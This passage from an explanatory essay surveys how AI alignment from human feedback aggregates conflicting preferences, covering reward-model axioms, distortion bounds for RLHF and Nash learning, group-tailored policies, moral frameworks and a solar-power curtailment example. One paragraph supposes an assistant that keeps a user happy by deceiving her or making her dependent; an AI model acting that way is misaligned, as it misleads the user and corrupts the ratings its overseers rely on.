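Suppose the first group's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, and the second group's are 0, 2 and 1. The sum is 510 for A, 149 for B and 49 for C, so a utilitarian picks A. If the first group's utilities are 2, 1 and 0 instead, A's sum falls to 102 and a utilitarian picks B. The raters would make the same choices in both cases, so the company cannot tell from them which case it is in. Adding up Borda points amounts to assuming that each step down a ranking lowers every rater's utility by the same amount.

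Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this more generally. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method that always gives the same output for the same data can recover the order of average utilities in every population. Standard training recovers it in the special case where raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. In their example of how it can fail, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, 80 per cent of whom come from richer families. Most of the students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If reading about the grant lowers the well-being of each of 80 richer students by 1 unit and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by 50, leaving it out forgoes a net gain of 920 units.

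Asking raters about gambles would show the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes on each person's scale. As we saw with Ann and Bob, it would not show how to convert one group's scale to the other's.

### When every rater agrees and the model does not

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any reward. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the answers. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and each rater ranks answers using their own weights. They test it against two conditions.

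- Pareto optimality: if every rater ranks one answer above another, so does the reward model.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some choice of weights can produce it, the reward model produces it.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both, as can training with a wide class of other convex loss functions (formulas that penalise a poor fit). An example adapted from their proof has six answers, in three pairs of near-copies.

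| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 2 and 1.99 | 1 and 1 |
| B and its copy | 1 and 0.99 | 1 and 1 |
| C and its copy | 0 and −0.01 | 0 and 0.005 |

Sixty per cent of raters give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 40 per cent give them weights of −1 and 0. Everyone prefers the copy of C to C, but the best-fitting weights, about 0.27 and 0.01, rank C above its copy. The first group likes the copy because it has more of the second feature, and the second group because it has less of the first. The fitted weights reflect neither reason. This resembles the case of the two islanders who wanted a bridge for opposite reasons, except that none of the raters is mistaken about the facts, so overruling them is harder to justify.

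The fit also fails the second condition, because weights of 1 and 3 would produce the majority's whole ranking. If the model could give each answer any reward, it would at least satisfy Pareto optimality, as the Borda count does.

Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the answer that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It considers only rankings that some weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model, on both artificial and real preference data. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du design loss functions that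 correspond to other voting rules, so that a company could choose its rule deliberately.

### How much well-being can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a trained chatbot can fall short of the best average utility. They define the distortion of a training method as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. If the distortion is 2, people may get, on average, only half the utility that was possible. They make three main assumptions.

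- Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.
- A person picks the better of two answers with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in utility for that person and β is the same for everybody.
- The company has unlimited comparisons, but may have only one from each person.

If β is 5, people pick the better answer 99 per cent of the time when the difference is 1, but only 62 per cent of the time when it is 0.1. How often they pick the better answer therefore gives some information about how much better it is, which was missing when every rater chose with certainty.

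It doesn't carry enough. Suppose about 20 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. The minority nearly always chooses it and the majority only leans against it, so it wins half its comparisons. Every other pair of answers ties as well. The company sees nothing but coin tosses, and if there are many answers it can hardly hope to find the special one. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

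(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. Instead of using rewards, the company looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of their comparisons. The table gives approximate distortions for large β.

| Method | Chatbot may give any answer | Chatbot must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
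|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

This example shows how the exponential loss arises. Let β be 5, and suppose 97 per cent of people get a utility of 0.2 from answer D, 0 from E and 1 from F. The other 3 per cent get 1 from E and 0 from D and F. Almost every comparison is between F and either D or E. People choose D over F 3.2 per cent of the time and E over F 3.6 per cent of the time, so E gets a higher reward than D. This does harm if the chatbot almost never gave F before training and has to stay close to that behaviour, because training then pushes it towards E, which has an average utility of 0.03, rather than D, which has an average of 0.19. If the chatbot could give F, the higher reward for E would do no harm.

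*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, has since qualified this result. It studies RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards and traces the exponential loss to the mismatch in the example, between the answers people compared and the answers the chatbot gave before training. In a typical case, the distortion grows in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible. The title's description of RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner" seems fair as long as companies collect comparisons between answers their own chatbot is likely to give.

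All these limits weaken as β rises. If raters always choose their favourite, β is infinite and there is no guarantee. In the first example, Nash learning picks A, which beats both other answers. But if A is worth 0.02 to each of the 51 and B 0.01, while B is worth 1 to each of the 49, then A's total is about 1 and B's is nearly 50. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) shows that distortion can still be limited if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. The limit depends on the number of features, but not on the number of answers or voters.

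The assumption that β is the same for everyone also settles the question that occupied Robbins and Harsanyi. It treats a unit of Ann's utility as equal to a unit of Bob's if each makes their choices equally reliable. If Bob answers carefully and Ann hastily, Bob will seem to have more at stake. Distortion is also a ratio, so utility needs a meaningful zero. A company can use the bounds to judge how well a method serves average utility on this scale, but not to justify the scale itself.

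### One answer for everyone, or one for each group

A company can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different users different answers. If half of all users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get 0 from A and 1 from B, giving everyone the same answer produces an average utility of 0.5. A chatbot that knows which group each user belongs to can give everyone a utility of 1.

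*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for possibly overlapping groups that the company names in advance, such as students and parents. Training a separate policy for each group fails when a person belongs to more than one, since that person can receive only one answer. The method instead combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to and updates them from a single comparison. Given enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion in every group at once, and it does much better in groups whose members share a favourite.

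The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the held-out ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

Tailoring works well for coffee because one drinker's cup doesn't affect another's. But if Ann asks a chatbot to help her write a misleading advertisement, an answer tailored to her can harm Bob, who isn't part of the conversation. And no one can tailor a single road or hospital budget to each person. In such cases the company has to decide whose interests prevail.

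### Four moral bases for an objective

| Moral basis | What it compares | What it adds up | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | People's gains and losses | Everyone's weighted utility | Utilities in a common unit |
| Worst-off group | Groups' levels of reward | Rewards within each group | Group membership and a common zero |
| Contractualist | People's claims or objections | Usually nothing | Reasons, and terms people would accept |
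| Capabilities | What each person can do with and without the system | Nothing across people | People's plans, rights and circumstances |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in *Human Compatible* (2019) to argue that a machine acting for many people should be utilitarian and maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell dropped the theorem's assumption that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. They proved that for a machine's plan to be Pareto optimal by each person's own beliefs, the weights must shift over time towards whoever predicted events better.

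Suppose again that Ann puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent and Bob puts it at 20 per cent, and that the machine starts with equal weights. If it rains, the machine must from then on count Ann's utility four times as heavily as Bob's. If it stays dry, it must do the opposite. Both accept the plan beforehand because each expects to be right. This is the spurious unanimity of the two duellists. The main weakness of the proposal is that, if it rains, Bob's interests count for less because he was wrong about the weather. A company could avoid this by using one set of probabilities for everyone, but Ann and Bob might then both prefer a different plan. The utilitarian still needs the exchange rate between people that comparisons cannot supply.

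*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to the worst-off group instead. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest. Participants behind the veil of ignorance in the harvesting-game experiment would probably have favored this objective.

But the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between rewards, so their levels can't be compared across groups. With rewards for A, B and C of 10, 1 and 0 in the first group and 0, 2 and 1 in the second, the lowest reward is 0 under A, 1 under B and 0 under C, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to all of the second group's rewards fits their choices equally well, but it raises the lowest reward under A to 10, and the rule then picks A. Whoever sets the zero point for each group's rewards therefore decides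 which group counts as worst off. The result also depends on how finely one divides people into groups, since a large group can hide a badly served minority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try something similar without identifying any groups. Their reward model estimates a distribution of rewards for each answer, and they judge the answer by the bottom 1 per cent of that distribution. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test prompts were attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases. One of their models, using the bottom 1 per cent, did so in 13 per cent, with only slightly lower accuracy in judging helpfulness. The conflict in this data was between two sets of instructions to raters, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method protects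 a minority of users.

Contractualists doubt that a company should aggregate preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences often fail to represent what people value. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling similarly hold that a company must be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They think the right principles are those that result from a fair process, because people in a plural society won't agree on one theory of value.

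Real negotiation is too slow for a chatbot that answers in seconds. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that AI systems approximate the agreement the parties would reach, using quick rules of thumb in some cases and more effort in others. This makes contractualism usable, but critics worry most that the system relies on a prediction that a person would agree, without getting their actual agreement, and that the person may have no way to object when the prediction is wrong. A fair process also needs a rule for settling disagreements, and if the parties vote on the principles, the problems of aggregation return.

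London and Heidari, in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), build on the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum. They say an AI system meaningfully benefits someone if it makes that person better able to pursue their own plans and respects their rights. An assistant that keeps a user happy by deceiving her, or that makes her dependent on it, fails this test even if she rates it highly, so a reward model fitted only to her ratings could not detect the failure. But these conditions concern how each person is treated, so they help less when a system must choose between expanding Ann's abilities and expanding Bob's. That choice would also require the weights that Sen left to public debate.

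### What developers say

AI companies' published rules mostly concern whose instructions a chatbot should follow. In the versions of its Model Spec published in 2025, OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then users' instructions. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, businesses that use Claude, and users, and it says Claude should care about other people its actions affect. A ranking of instructions gives little guidance on how to weigh one user's gain against another's loss, or how to combine ratings from people who disagree.

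These documents describe intended behaviour, and researchers have to check separately whether the systems behave that way. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared language models' answers with US opinion surveys. The models reflected the views of some groups much better than others, and did poorly with people over 65, among others. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results don't apply to today's chatbots, but they do show that a model can represent some groups badly without its developer having decided that it should.

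### Sharing a power line

An automated system that divides one scarce resource is an easier case. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for designing such systems. The engineer first states what each person loses under each outcome. She then decides which comparisons between people she can defend, chooses a rule that relies only on those, and publishes the rule with its assumption about comparisons.

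The main example is solar power. When homes produce more electricity than the grid can carry, the operator must order some of them to cut back. Suppose Ann could send 10 kilowatts and Bob 4, but the line can carry only 8. Each of Bob's kilowatts uses twice as much of the line's capacity as one of Ann's because he lives at the far end.

| Rule | Comparison needed | Ann sends | Bob sends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
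| Smallest total cut | Units | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Smallest cut for whoever loses most | Levels | 6.7 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Largest product of power sent | None, but a benchmark | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The first two rows assume that losing a kilowatt is equally bad for Ann and Bob. If it is three times as bad for Bob, minimising total losses reverses the result: Bob sends 4 and Ann sends nothing. The product rule still gives 4 and 2, because rescaling one person's gains doesn't affect it. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend the product rule when the operator cannot verify how bad losses are for each person.

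The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result by relaxing its independence condition, since it measures everyone's gains from a fixed benchmark, here a complete shutdown. A different benchmark can change the division. The operator also delivers a quarter less power than she could have, which is a large loss if the two households' costs are the same.

If the designer can compare both levels and units of well-being across people, she may combine the average loss with a penalty for inequality. Minimising inequality alone would run into the levelling-down objection. For example, minimising the Gini index would mean choosing losses of 3 and 3 over losses of 1 and 2, even though both people would be worse off.

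Fairness is easier to achieve when the decision is repeated than in Diamond's example of a single prize, because the operator can measure how much each home has lost and favour Bob tomorrow if he lost more today. She then has to decide whether to equalise expected losses, each day's losses or the total over a year.

The operator rarely observes people's true losses. People have a reason to exaggerate if she asks, so she may rely on something she can measure, such as kilowatts cut. The division is then fair only to the extent that this measure tracks those losses. A kilowatt cut counts the same for a household that needs the income from its panels to pay for medicine as for one that doesn't. Still, the operator knows which homes are connected to the line and what a shutdown would mean for each. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such list of the people affected and no equally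 obvious benchmark.
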